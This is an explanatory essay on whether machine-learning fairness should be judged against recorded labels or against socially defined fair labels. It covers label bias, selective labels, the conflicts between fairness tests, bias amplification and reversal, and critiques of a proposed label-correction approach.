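# Should fairness be measured against recorded labels or against society's notion of the correct outcome?

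## Labels, training and the usual tests of fairness

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how systems that learn from data treat different groups of people, and of how to detect and correct unequal treatment. It matters most where these systems help decide who gets a job, a loan, bail or medical care. Such a system, called a model, is a rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction. Developers derive the rule from past cases. For example, an employer supplies the files of earlier applicants, each with a label recording whether the firm hired that person, and a training procedure searches for the rule that best predicts the labels from the files. If the firm used to reject good applicants because of their race or sex, its labels pass that discrimination on to the model. People who later check the model for fairness usually compare its predictions with the same labels.

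Researchers disagree about what to do with such labels. Some think a fairness check should compare predictions with the record, because that is the evidence people have. Others would compare predictions with the outcome that people in a society consider correct, whether or not anyone recorded it. Still others, drawing on measurement theory, see the record as a faulty measurement of something real, such as skill or illness, and would correct it by measuring more accurately. To follow the dispute, readers need to know how labels arise and how the common statistical tests use them.

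### Where labels come from

Some labels record a decision, such as whether someone was hired, admitted or refused credit. Others record a later outcome, such as a repaid loan or a new arrest.

A decision label reflects the judgement of whoever made the decision. Developers use such labels anyway, according to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), because nobody can observe an applicant's true quality. Past hiring or admission decisions stand in for it, and the model may then inherit any unjustified preferences the evaluators had.

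Labels based on outcomes can also be biased. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, discusses bail, where developers keep judges' prejudices out of the label by training risk tools on what defendants did later instead of what judges decided. But no one can observe who committed a crime, so developers count arrests, which discriminatory policing can distort. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics of the time, in which police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants whose records show no new offence may well have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, a fairness check on such data can mislead.

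Many labels mix the two kinds. A performance review comes after the hiring decision, but it is also a manager's opinion. Sales figures seem more objective, though customers may have prejudices about whom they buy from. A missed court date is about as objective as an outcome label gets, because the court knows exactly who came. Even there, *Introduction* distinguishes defendants who could not get time off work from those who were avoiding prosecution.

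Outcome labels also exist only for some people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Detention before trial similarly hides what a defendant would have done if free. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for families whom officials chose to investigate. Researchers call these selective labels. An error rate computed from them covers only the people whom an earlier decision-maker approved, released or investigated. Developers often have to choose between these labels and decision labels, which exist for every applicant because a firm decides on each one, but which record the firm's judgement rather than what happened.

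The *recorded label* is the decision or outcome listed for a person in the data. The *target* is the property the label stands for, such as being qualified or being ill; some authors call it the construct. A *fair label* is the label a person would have under a stated standard of correct treatment, whether or not anyone recorded it. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should not drive the decision. Data have *label bias* when the errors in the recorded labels depend on the protected attribute. Isley and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for any proxy that differs systematically from the outcome of interest. *Selection bias* is a skew in who enters the data, not in which labels they get.

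### What training does with a label

Most of these models come from supervised learning, which turns the search for a good rule into an optimisation problem. The developer has *n* past cases. Each case consists of features $x_i$, such as grades, work history and an interview score, and a recorded label $y_i$. The developer also picks a loss function, which puts a cost on each wrong prediction. Hardt and Recht, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), define the empirical risk of a predictor $f$ on a set of cases $S$ as its average loss:

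$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

*Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing, from a given family of predictors, the one with the smallest $R_S[f]$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the empirical risk is the share of recorded labels that the predictor gets wrong. That loss is computationally hard to minimise directly, so developers minimise smoother ones and hope that this also minimises the share of wrong predictions.

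A developer who knew the whole population could write down the best predictor for the simple loss. *Classification*, a later chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, explains that this predictor gives a person the positive label whenever more than half of the people with the same features have that label. If a firm hired 60% of its past applicants with a certain degree and interview score, the error-minimising model would recommend all such applicants, but it would recommend none if the firm had hired 40% of them.

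The formula uses only the recorded label, $y_i$. If the firm once refused a qualified woman, a predictor that would have hired her incurs a loss of 1, just as it would for hiring someone unfit for the job. Good performance on new data does not solve this problem. Generalisation, in the technical sense, means that performance on past cases carries over to new cases from the same source, and here the same firm labels the new cases.

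### Three tests and the labels they use

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, applied to a firm, and the record lists 50 applicants from A and 30 from B as hired. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the positive label, so on this record the base rates are 50% for A and 30% for B. $G$ denotes a person's group, $Y$ the label and $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction.

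*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions, so the model must select the same share of A as of B. Formally, this is $\hat{Y} \perp G$, where $\perp$ means that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. The label $Y$ does not appear, so an auditor can run this test with only a list of predictions and a list of group memberships.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed *equalized odds*, a test that compares error rates across groups. Among people with the positive label, the model must select the same share of each group (the true positive rate), and likewise among people with the negative label (the false positive rate). In symbols, the test is $\hat{Y} \perp G \mid Y$, which means that the prediction is independent of the group among people with the same label.

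*Predictive parity* conditions on the prediction instead of the label. Among the people the model selects, the same share must have the positive label in each group. Chouldechova defines the test for positive predictions only. The full independence statement, $Y \perp G \mid \hat{Y}$, also covers rejections, so the same share of rejected people must have the negative label in each group.

Equalized odds and predictive parity both depend on $Y$, so neither can be computed until someone decides what $Y$ is, and the usual choice is the recorded label. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work at Facebook, that tests such as equalized odds treat measured labels as the truth. They add that papers on these methods commonly admit that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. Hardt and colleagues themselves call $Y$ the true outcome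 and warn in their conclusions that its measurement may be unreliable or biased.

Demographic parity avoids that dependence but has its own problems. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm could choose carefully from group A and carelessly from group B and still pass, and that when base rates differ, a prediction that matches the outcome $Y$ perfectly fails the test. The second objection assumes that $Y$ is the right thing to match.

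The three tests also conflict with one another. When base rates differ between groups, a prediction that is at all informative about the label and satisfies equalized odds or predictive parity must select the groups at different rates, which violates demographic parity. Equalized odds and predictive parity conflict unless prediction is perfect, because equal error rates in groups with different shares of positives lead to different proportions of mistakes among the people selected or rejected.

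Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the best-known form of the result, against the background of a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Their theorem is about scores, such as a 70% chance of a new arrest, and about three conditions on them:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 70%, about 70% have the positive label, and likewise for every other score.
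- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive label have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with the negative label have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the features allow perfect prediction or the base rates are equal. Even for them to hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

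Chouldechova reached the version for yes-or-no predictions through one equation. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV the share of selected people who have the positive label, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot \mathrm{TPR}$$

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but $p$ is not, FPR must differ too, unless it is zero. Suppose a fallible model selects 50 people from the firm's group A, of whom 40 have the positive label, and 30 from group B, of whom 24 have it. PPV and TPR are both 80% in each group. But the model wrongly selects 10 of the 50 people in A with the negative label, or 20%, and 6 of the 70 in B, or about 9%.

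A base rate is calculated from labels. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the positive and negative classes as the "correct" answer, in quotation marks, and their examples include defendants whom police will arrest again. If $Y$ were defined differently, the two groups' base rates might be equal, and the theorem would no longer rule out meeting all of its fairness conditions at once.

### One record and three stories

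Why did the firm hire 50 people from A and only 30 from B? At least three stories fit the record.

1. Each group had 50 qualified people, and the firm wrongly refused 20 from B.
2. B had 30 qualified people, because of unequal schooling.
3. B had 30 qualified people, for a reason that nobody thinks unjust.

In each story, everyone the firm hired was qualified. The copying model selects exactly the people the firm hired. The equal-selection model selects 50 people from each group. In story 1 these are the 50 who are qualified, including the 20 qualified people in B whom the firm refused. The two models differ on 20 of the 200 applicants.

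| | Copying model | Equal-selection model |
|---|---|---|
| Share selected, A and B | 50% and 30% | 50% and 50% |
| **Against the record** | | |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 29% |
| **Against story 1's fair labels** | | |
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 100% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
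| False positive rate, A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

The copying model passes equalized odds against the recorded labels because a prediction identical to the label always passes, which Hardt and colleagues count as a strength of their test. Under story 1, however, the same model selects all 50 of A's qualified people but only 30 of B's 50. Predictive parity in Chouldechova's form does not reveal this gap even when the auditor has the fair labels, because everyone the model selects is qualified in both groups. The harm falls on people the model rejects. Of the 70 rejected in B, 20 are qualified, while none of the 50 rejected in A are. The equal-selection model has the opposite problem, because an auditor who trusts the recorded labels would find that it wrongly selects 20 of the 70 people in B with the negative label and nobody in A, and might well report a bias in B's favour.

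In a lending example from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), as in story 1, the true target does not depend on the protected attribute but the recorded label is biased. Demographic parity was the only fairness constraint that worked, because all the others relied on the biased label. This works only when the true target has the same base rate in each group. Under story 3, a firm that hired 50 people from each group to satisfy demographic parity would hire 20 unqualified people from B.

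The numbers are identical in Stories 2 and 3. In both, the record is right about who was qualified on the day, and the copying model makes no mistakes about it. The stories differ in how B came to have 30 qualified people. That difference changes some of B's fair labels if the standard of correct treatment is the ability applicants would have had after equal schooling, but not if it is their present ability to do the job.

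The recorded data cannot show which explanation is true. *Introduction* describes a similar case, in which a hiring model predicts performance ratings from college grades and interview scores, and one group has lower ratings. The lower ratings could result from biased managers, an unwelcoming workplace, unequal education, a real difference between the groups, or some combination of these, and the data do not show which.

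Hardt and colleagues proved a related result using two imaginary populations with the same joint statistics of label, group and score. In one, the outcome depends directly on group membership, and the most accurate score uses membership or a close substitute for it, which looks like profiling. In the other, membership affects wealth and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying a loan, so the most accurate score is wealth. No test based only on those statistics can tell the two populations apart. Access to the features also helps little without assumptions about what they mean or what causes what. The proof assumes the labels are correct, so doubt about the labels is an additional problem.

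An auditor therefore can't use the data alone to judge the firm's model by equalized odds or predictive parity. The auditor first has to decide whether $Y$ is the label the firm recorded or the label each applicant should have had.

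## When training on biased labels reproduces the bias

A model trained on biased labels can reproduce the bias, but it can also increase, remove or reverse it. The result depends on which labels are wrong, what the features reveal and how a firm uses the predictions. People often describe the danger of biased records as "bias in, bias out", meaning that a model with the fewest errors on prejudiced decisions will repeat the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this folk wisdom and show that it sometimes fails.

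### How a cut-off enlarges a bias

Suppose a firm lists a share $b$ of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified, picks them at random, and makes no other mistakes. Among B's applicants with a given set of features, let $q$ be the share who really are qualified. The record then shows a positive label for only $(1-b)q$ of them. An error-minimising model needs a recorded chance above one half, so if it receives each person's group as an input, it selects from B only when

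$$(1-b)\,q > \frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{1}{2(1-b)}$$

The threshold for group A stays at 0.5. The threshold for group B is 0.625 when $b$ is 0.2 and about 0.83 when $b$ is 0.4. When $b$ reaches 0.5, group B's threshold is 1 and the model selects nobody from that group.

Consider applicants whose features give them a 60% chance of being qualified, and let $b$ be 0.2. Their chance of being labelled qualified is 60% in group A and 48% in group B, so the model selects all of them in A and none in B. The firm mislabelled a fifth of the qualified applicants in this part of B, but the model rejects all the qualified applicants there.

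Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study the same error for firms whose two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it should lend only above an 80% chance of repayment. Label errors at rate $b$ divide that cut-off by $1-b$, so an error rate of 20% raises it to 100% and shuts out group B. In an experiment with FICO credit scores, they lowered the recorded repayment chances of Black borrowers. A lender that simply maximised its expected profit on these data excluded the whole group at fairly low rates of bias.

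Positive cases can also be missing from the data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) compares missing positives with mislabelled ones in a setting where even the best possible rule is sometimes wrong. Suppose two thirds of the people this rule would select are truly positive. If more than a quarter of B's positives are mislabelled as negative, most of the people the rule would select from B appear negative, and the error-minimising model rejects everyone in B. If positives are missing instead, it does so only when more than half are missing. Mislabelling does more damage because each error removes a positive case and adds a negative one. If the best rule is never wrong, a model can still learn it from enough data, even with positives missing.

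The bias therefore grows most where the features predict the outcome poorly. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured this growth in a task without protected groups. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was sad or happy. Half of the sets were sad, but participants called 53% of all sets sad. An image classifier trained on their judgements called 65% sad. A second group of people, who saw the first group's answers before judging new sets, called about 55% sad, which is not a statistically significant increase.

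Glickman and Sharot then created two sets of labels, each with 53% "sad". The classifier had the same 3-point skew as its data when the labels were otherwise correct, but it classified every set of faces as sad when they were otherwise random. This happened because of the cut-off. With random labels, each set of faces has a 53% chance of being labeled "sad", so always choosing "sad" produces the fewest errors.

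### When training removes the bias

In story 1 of the previous section, each group had 50 qualified applicants and the firm wrongly refused 20 from B, so $b$ is 0.4. Suppose that the firm refused them at random and that the features show exactly who is qualified. Qualified people in B then have a 60% chance of being recorded as accepted, and unqualified people have a 0% chance. The model selects all 50 qualified people in B, which undoes the firm's bias. This produces 20 errors when measured against the record, but the features don't distinguish those 20 people from the other 30, and rejecting all 50 would produce 30 errors.

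The outcome changes if the refusals follow a pattern. Suppose the 20 people all live in one postcode, and the model receives postcodes. Qualified people from B then have a recorded chance of 0% in that postcode and 100% elsewhere, so the model repeats every wrongful refusal and scores perfectly against the record. More detailed features help a model find qualified people, but they can also let it pick out those the firm treated unfairly.

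Even random refusals do harm if the firm ranks applicants for limited places. Qualified people from B score 0.6 and those from A score 1.0, so the firm ranks B's qualified applicants below A's. With 50 places, it would fill all of them from A, whereas its own biased decisions gave B 30 places out of 80.

Isley and colleagues found the same effect of ranking in 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct. They then added points to men's scores and subtracted the same number, on average, from women's. They trained a model on the altered scores without giving it the applicants' recorded gender. When the average change reached 2.5 points, almost no women remained in the top 20% of the model's ranking. As a group, the people in that top 20% also had lower original scores than before, because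 weaker men had displaced stronger women.

### Hiding the group

If a model receives neither the group nor anything that reveals it, it gives the same score to people with the same features. In story 1, the record lists 80 of the 100 qualified applicants as hired, so every qualified person scores 0.8 and B no longer ranks below A.

The wrong labels still raise the bar, but now by the same amount for both groups. Let $s$ be B's share of the qualified people with given features, and let $q$ now cover both groups together. The recorded chance is $q(1-bs)$. With $b$ at 0.4 and $s$ at one half, the bar is 0.625 for everyone, instead of 0.5 for A and 0.83 for B. Borderline applicants from A lose places because of the firm's prejudice against B.

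Removing every clue to a person's group is difficult. Isley and colleagues' model used embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text) for each applicant's essays, letters, résumé and transcripts. A second model could infer gender from these embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Replacing names, pronouns and similar cues with neutral ones lowered the AUC only to 81%.

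Isley and colleagues had more success by discarding the embeddings and scoring each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. The scores predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 62%. Changing the gender cues in an application had almost no effect on the model's predictions, and the model admitted more women and stronger classes than the alternatives did. But the quality of the admitted class fell when the researchers simulated evaluators who gave extra credit for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men than women hold. The criteria included the subject of the degree, so the model could reproduce this bias much as it could reproduce refusals by postcode.

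### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong labels on five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images. In the training data, they changed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged, withheld the protected attribute from the models and repeated each experiment ten times.

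The table gives the average share of truly positive people whom the models identified. Proxy strength is the AUC for predicting the protected attribute from the other features. The figures come from neural networks for the images and logistic regression for the rest.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Disadvantaged group: no flips | 20% flipped | 100% flipped | Advantaged group: no flips | 100% flipped |
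|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, women | >99% | 44% | 40% | 3% | 46% | 52% |
| Adult (high income), unmarried people | 99% | 29% | 22% | 2% | 65% | 65% |
| Crime (low-crime communities), non-white | 98% | 57% | 50% | 18% | 90% | 85% |
| Adult (high income), women | 93% | 53% | 40% | 5% | 61% | 60% |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, dark skin | 89% | 61% | 53% | 42% | 70% | 70% |
| German (good credit), age 25 or under | 79% | 82% | 78% | 54% | 89% | 79% |
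| Compas (no new offence), African-American | 69% | 68% | 55% | 7% | 85% | 22% |
| Folktables (employed), non-white | 68% | 79% | 77% | 66% | 83% | 75% |

The disadvantaged group's rate fell in every row. Flipping 20% of labels widened the gap between the groups by a statistically significant amount in four of the eight comparisons. For women in the Adult data, from the 1994 US census, it cut the true positive rate by about a quarter, more than the share of labels flipped.

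As the argument about hiding the group predicts, the advantaged group hardly suffered where proxies were strong, but both groups suffered where they were weak. In the Compas data, flipping every label only narrowed the gap from 17 to 15 percentage points, because the models now missed most of the people in both groups who did not reoffend. A fairness test that measures only the gap would not detect this. Results on Folktables, also census data, changed least because non-white people make up only 11% of it, so their labels have little influence on a rule that both groups share.

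These experiments measure only the harm from added bias. Ceccon and colleagues treat the original labels as correct, although Compas labels depend on arrests. They also pick at random which labels to flip, while real prejudice may follow a feature that the model can use.

The same researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data to test underrepresentation, which many people regard as a main cause of unfair models. This usually did much less damage than flipping labels. Removing 80% of the women from the Adult data left the true positive rate for women at 53%, and removing all of them lowered it to 41%. Flipping the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women had about the same effect as removing every woman. For unmarried people, removal raised the rate from 29% to 37%.

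This finding has two limits. A model can work without data on B only if a rule learned from A also works for B, and Blum and Stangl assume that it may not. Ceccon and colleagues also removed both positive and negative cases, whereas the harm in Blum and Stangl's model comes specifically from losing positive cases.

Ceccon and colleagues add that when 20% of the labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The gap was smaller without the group in six of eight comparisons, but most of the differences were well within the variation between runs. The evidence is clearest for unmarried people, but leaving them out also narrowed the gap when their labels were correct.

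### Fairness tests on faulty labels

Developers can require a model to pass a fairness test on the record during training. Liao and Naghizadeh worked out which tests still hold in reality when a firm records a random share of B's qualified people as unqualified:

- Demographic parity still holds, because it does not use labels.
- Equal true positive rates still hold. The people in B whom the record lists as qualified are a random sample of all B's qualified people, so they give the right rate.
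- Equal false positive rates fail. The people in B whom the record lists as unqualified include some qualified ones, so B's false positive rate looks different from what it is, as it did in story 1. Equalized odds therefore generally fails as well.

The result for true positive rates holds only if the errors are random. In the postcode example they are not, and the model has equal true positive rates on the recorded labels but not on the correct ones, like the copying model in the previous section. The direction of the errors also matters. If the firm records some of A's unqualified people as qualified, equal false positive rates on the recorded labels still hold on the correct ones, but equal true positive rates generally do not. Neither kind of error affects demographic parity, though mistakes in measuring the features can make all three tests unreliable.

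Passing a test also does not restore the decisions that correct labels would have produced. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, errors in B's labels raise the thresholds for both groups under all three constraints, because each constraint links the two thresholds. B's threshold rises more under demographic parity than under equal true positive rates, at least when few people in B are qualified and the error rate is low. In the FICO experiment, however, every constraint prevented Black borrowers from being excluded completely.

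*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that demographic parity removed every disparity in its lending example because the bias was simple, shifting the whole group's labels in the same way. In a further simulation, the bias penalised group members below the median on one feature and favoured those above it. Demographic parity still equalised acceptance rates, but some disparities remained.

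Brown and Dai, in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, combined several of these error patterns in one model and tested existing fairness methods on synthetic and census data. Most methods were fairly robust, but the results of one that adjusts predictions after training depended heavily on whether the errors affected only B's positives or also A's negatives. The number of errors made little difference to that method's results.

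### Decisions, outcomes and bias reversal

Prejudice can also affect who has a label, even when every label is correct. A firm that trains a model on job performance has labels only for the people it hired. Rambachan and Roth show that the model may then favour the group that the firm treated worse, an effect they call bias reversal.

For example, suppose all applicants from A and B have identical files. Interviewers notice something that the files leave out, and it divides each group into three equal classes. People in these classes have a 90%, 60% or 30% chance of doing well in the job. The firm hires the top two classes from A but only the top class from B. A model that receives the file and the group, but not the interviewers' impressions, will make different predictions depending on its label:

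| Label | People in the training data | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did well in the job | Those hired | 75% | 90% |
| Was hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Was hired and did well | All applicants | 50% | 30% |

A model trained on performance favours B, because the firm hired only B's best applicants. A model trained on hiring decisions favours A, and with a cut-off at one half it would select everyone from A and nobody from B. The label in the last row counts everyone the firm refused as a failure, so a model trained on it also favours A. Rambachan and Roth prove general versions of all three results. As prejudice against a group grows, predictions of outcomes among selected people become more favourable to that group or stay the same, while predictions based on the other two labels become less favourable.

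They illustrated this with records of police stops in New York City from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. Prejudice here means searching Black people on weaker suspicion, so more of the Black people searched carry nothing illegal. The researchers simulated different levels of prejudice by deleting some searches from the data, and they withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the half it rated riskier. Models trained to predict whether someone would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, placed more Black people in that half.

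Bias reversal requires the decision-maker to use information that the model lacks, and to hold one group to a different standard while otherwise judging people accurately, apart from random error. Stereotypes, or less accurate judgements about one group, could have other effects. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, directly or through other features; otherwise the effect can go in either direction. Most importantly, the outcome itself must be free of bias. If managers underrate the work of B's employees, the performance labels are wrong and the earlier problems return.

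B's advantage is also a mistake. On average, 60% of applicants in each group would do well, so the model overestimates both groups, and B more. Checking the model against the performance of past hires would not reveal this, because its predictions are correct for them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) similarly warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that such checks can overstate the accuracy of bail systems. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes. Their corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately and no longer discriminated, in the sense that they treated people with the same potential outcomes alike.

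## The argument that fairness means matching society's notion of the correct outcome

The bail correction just described is still meant to recover a fact, what each defendant would have done if free. A larger change would be to replace the recorded labels with those that society considers correct, and to call a model fair when it matches them. *The Impossibility Theorem of Machine Fairness* (Saravanakumar, 2020) states this position and gives it a mathematical form.

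### From conflicting tests to a fair label

Saravanakumar starts from the conflict between demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and explains it with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. The argument assumes that the label depends on a person's group and that the prediction is related to the label. Each test then needs a different diagram:

- Equalized odds needs the label to lie between the group and the prediction, so that the two are related only through the label.
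- Predictive parity needs the prediction to lie between the group and the label.
- Demographic parity needs arrows from both the group and the prediction to point into the label, which leaves group and prediction unrelated.

No diagram satisfies two of the tests at once, though the diagrams leave out the exception of perfect prediction. A developer whose system passes one test can therefore expect critics to cite another that it fails. Saravanakumar concludes that developers need a better goal.

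The proposed goal rests on a diagnosis. Models are unfair, on this view, because the data treat one outcome as correct and society thinks another outcome correct. Ordinary training only brings predictions closer to the data. It looks for the predictor that disagrees least often with the recorded labels:

$$f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f\; P_{(x_i,\,y_i)\sim D}\,(y_i \neq \hat{y}_i)$$

Here ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, $D$ is the source of the data, and $\arg\min_f$ means the predictor $f$ that makes the probability smallest. A fair classifier should instead disagree least often with the fair labels:

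$$f_{\text{fair}} = \arg\min_f\; P_{(x_i,\,y_i)\sim D}\,(y_i^{\text{fair}} \neq \hat{y}_i), \qquad y_i^{\text{fair}} = f_c(y_i)$$

The *correction function* $f_c$ turns recorded labels into fair ones. In story 1, where the firm wrongly refused 20 of B's 50 qualified applicants, an ideal correction function would change those 20 refusals to acceptances and leave the other 180 labels unchanged.

The two formulas describe the same training procedure with different labels, so all the moral content of the proposal is in $f_c$. Saravanakumar requires only that $f_c$ follow some socially acceptable criterion, and doesn't say who should choose the criterion. Changing the labels also changes what counts as an error. Saravanakumar questions the common view that fairness reduces accuracy, since a model that departs from the recorded labels may be moving towards the labels it ought to match.

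Society can disagree with a record because it is wrong about who was qualified, as in story 1, or because people reject the decision it supports even though the record is right. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give car insurance as an example of the second case. Male drivers had more accidents, so charging women less fitted the data, but in March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer do so from December 2012. A correction function could cover both cases, but it would correct a mistake about individuals in the first and apply a rule about which facts a decision may use in the second.

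### A switch between the data and a fairness rule

Saravanakumar also sketches how a correction might work. Each person has a correction variable, $C$, which acts as a switch. When $C$ is 1, the prediction follows the data. When $C$ is 0, a fairness rule decides. With $d$ for the data-driven classifier and $r$ for the fairness rule, the prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = C\,d(Y) + (1-C)\,r(G)$$

The fairness rule uses only the person's group, $G$. The switch is set at random, with a probability that depends on the group. Saravanakumar compares this to the ε-greedy strategy in reinforcement learning, in which a system usually takes the action that looks best from past experience but occasionally tries a random one. The developer adjusts the probability of switching according to how unfair the data are and how far the new model should depart from them. Saravanakumar wants the switch to block the recorded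 label's influence for disadvantaged people but sees no need to block it for advantaged people.

Suppose the fairness rule in story 1 is "select", and it has a two-in-seven chance (about 29%) of applying to each person in B. The 30 people from B whom the firm hired keep their positive labels whether or not the rule applies to them. About 20 of the 70 it refused also get positive labels, so B's rate of positive labels rises to about 50%, the same as A's.

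Saravanakumar keeps loosened versions of demographic parity and equalized odds but rejects predictive parity. A fair model is meant to reverse some recorded labels of disadvantaged people, so its predictions should agree with the record less often for them than for others. In story 1, a model that selects exactly the qualified people agrees with the record on 100% of its selections in A but only 60% in B.

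However, the same model's selections are 100% correct in both groups when measured against the fair labels. The argument therefore counts against checking predictive parity against the recorded labels, not against predictive parity itself. The same model also fails equalized odds on the recorded labels, with false positive rates of 0% in A and 29% in B, so anyone who drops predictive parity for this reason should also stop checking equalized odds against those labels, which is more than Saravanakumar wants. The argument also doesn't apply to the model's refusals, although Saravanakumar states that it covers every prediction. The refusals all match the recorded labels in both groups, because the correction only turns refusals into acceptances.

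### What "sociological, not statistical" can mean

To support the diagnosis, Saravanakumar says that many papers have described fairness in machine learning as a sociological issue, not a statistical one, but cites none of them. Such arguments exist, and some support the idea of a fair label much less than others.

The most modest claim is that statistics cannot determine which fairness test to use. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that American researchers of educational and employment testing had reached this conclusion by the 1970s. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 led them to look for mathematical definitions of an unfair test, and by 1976 they had published the equivalents of equalized odds and predictive parity. They also found that the definitions conflicted. Robert Thorndike wrote in 1974 that a person's values are deeply involved in any judgement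 about the fair use of a test, and Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that values are implicit in the models and that researchers should deal with them explicitly. Thorndike had also questioned the labels in 1971, when he called earlier discussions oversimplified because they assumed that the available measure of success was perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, make the same point about machine learning. If a program that screens résumés wrongly accepts an applicant, the employer loses a little time, whereas a wrongful rejection can end the applicant's chances. In criminal justice, wrongly classifying people as dangerous can keep them locked up. Which error rate should be equal depends on what the errors do to people, and no calculation on the data can settle that.

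The argument also holds that social norms determine which patterns in the data are wrong to use. Saravanakumar gives the example of a model that predicts the mood of a text. It should be biased towards reading "despair" and "tragedy" as negative, but a similar statistical pattern involving race may be unacceptable. Selbst and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who argues that people draw distinctions all the time and that only cultural context shows when the basis for one is morally wrong. This claim fits the idea of a fair label because it explains why someone must bring in a standard from outside the data.

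Selbst and colleagues go further, arguing that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that attributing it to a technical tool is an "abstraction error". Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, describe the pursuit of fairness as a continual social negotiation between competing needs and visions of the good. They argue that researchers who call a conflict between three statistics an impossibility of fairness confuse the statistics with fairness itself. If these critics are right, replacing the recorded labels with better ones does not make a model fair either.

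### The objection that a corrected label is still an abstraction

A fair label is still an entry in a dataset, and to produce it someone has to reduce a society's views about a decision to a yes or no for each person. Selbst and colleagues discuss methods that remove bias from training data before a model learns from it. They consider this better than taking the data for granted, but they object that it still leaves out the wider context and treats bias as a mathematical problem. Their criticism applies directly to a correction function.

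A model's output is often not the final decision. Selbst and colleagues write that in most American jurisdictions a risk score is a recommendation, which a judge may ignore or depart from in a biased way, so a guarantee about the score may not hold for the people the judge detains. The same could happen at the hiring firm. Suppose its model matches story 1's fair labels perfectly and recommends 50 people from each group. If a manager follows every recommendation for A but overrules 20 of the 50 for B, the firm again hires 50 people from A and 30 from B.

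Fairness can also depend on the reason for a decision, which an outcome label leaves out. An employer who dismisses someone because of their race breaks the law, but dismissing the same person for another reason may be legal. The data would record "dismissed" in both cases, but changing the label to "kept" would correct it only in the first.

Developers who use a label also assume that it measures the right thing. Green and Hu point out that criminal sentences are supposed to deter crime, rehabilitate offenders, deliver just punishment and confine dangerous people, but only reoffending has been measured in a way that suits machine learning. A sentencing tool built with perfectly corrected reoffending labels could still lead judges to give too much weight to confining dangerous people. Green and Hu add that accurate predictions can be unjust. In their view, higher reoffending rates among Black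 Americans result from centuries of discrimination, so longer sentences based on those rates punish people for the conditions they had to live in.

Finally, people disagree about fairness and change their minds. Selbst and colleagues argue that writing one definition into code takes a side in a political dispute, and that doing so without an open process violates democratic ideals. Saravanakumar accepts that notions of fairness may change over time but does not say how a correction function should change with them.

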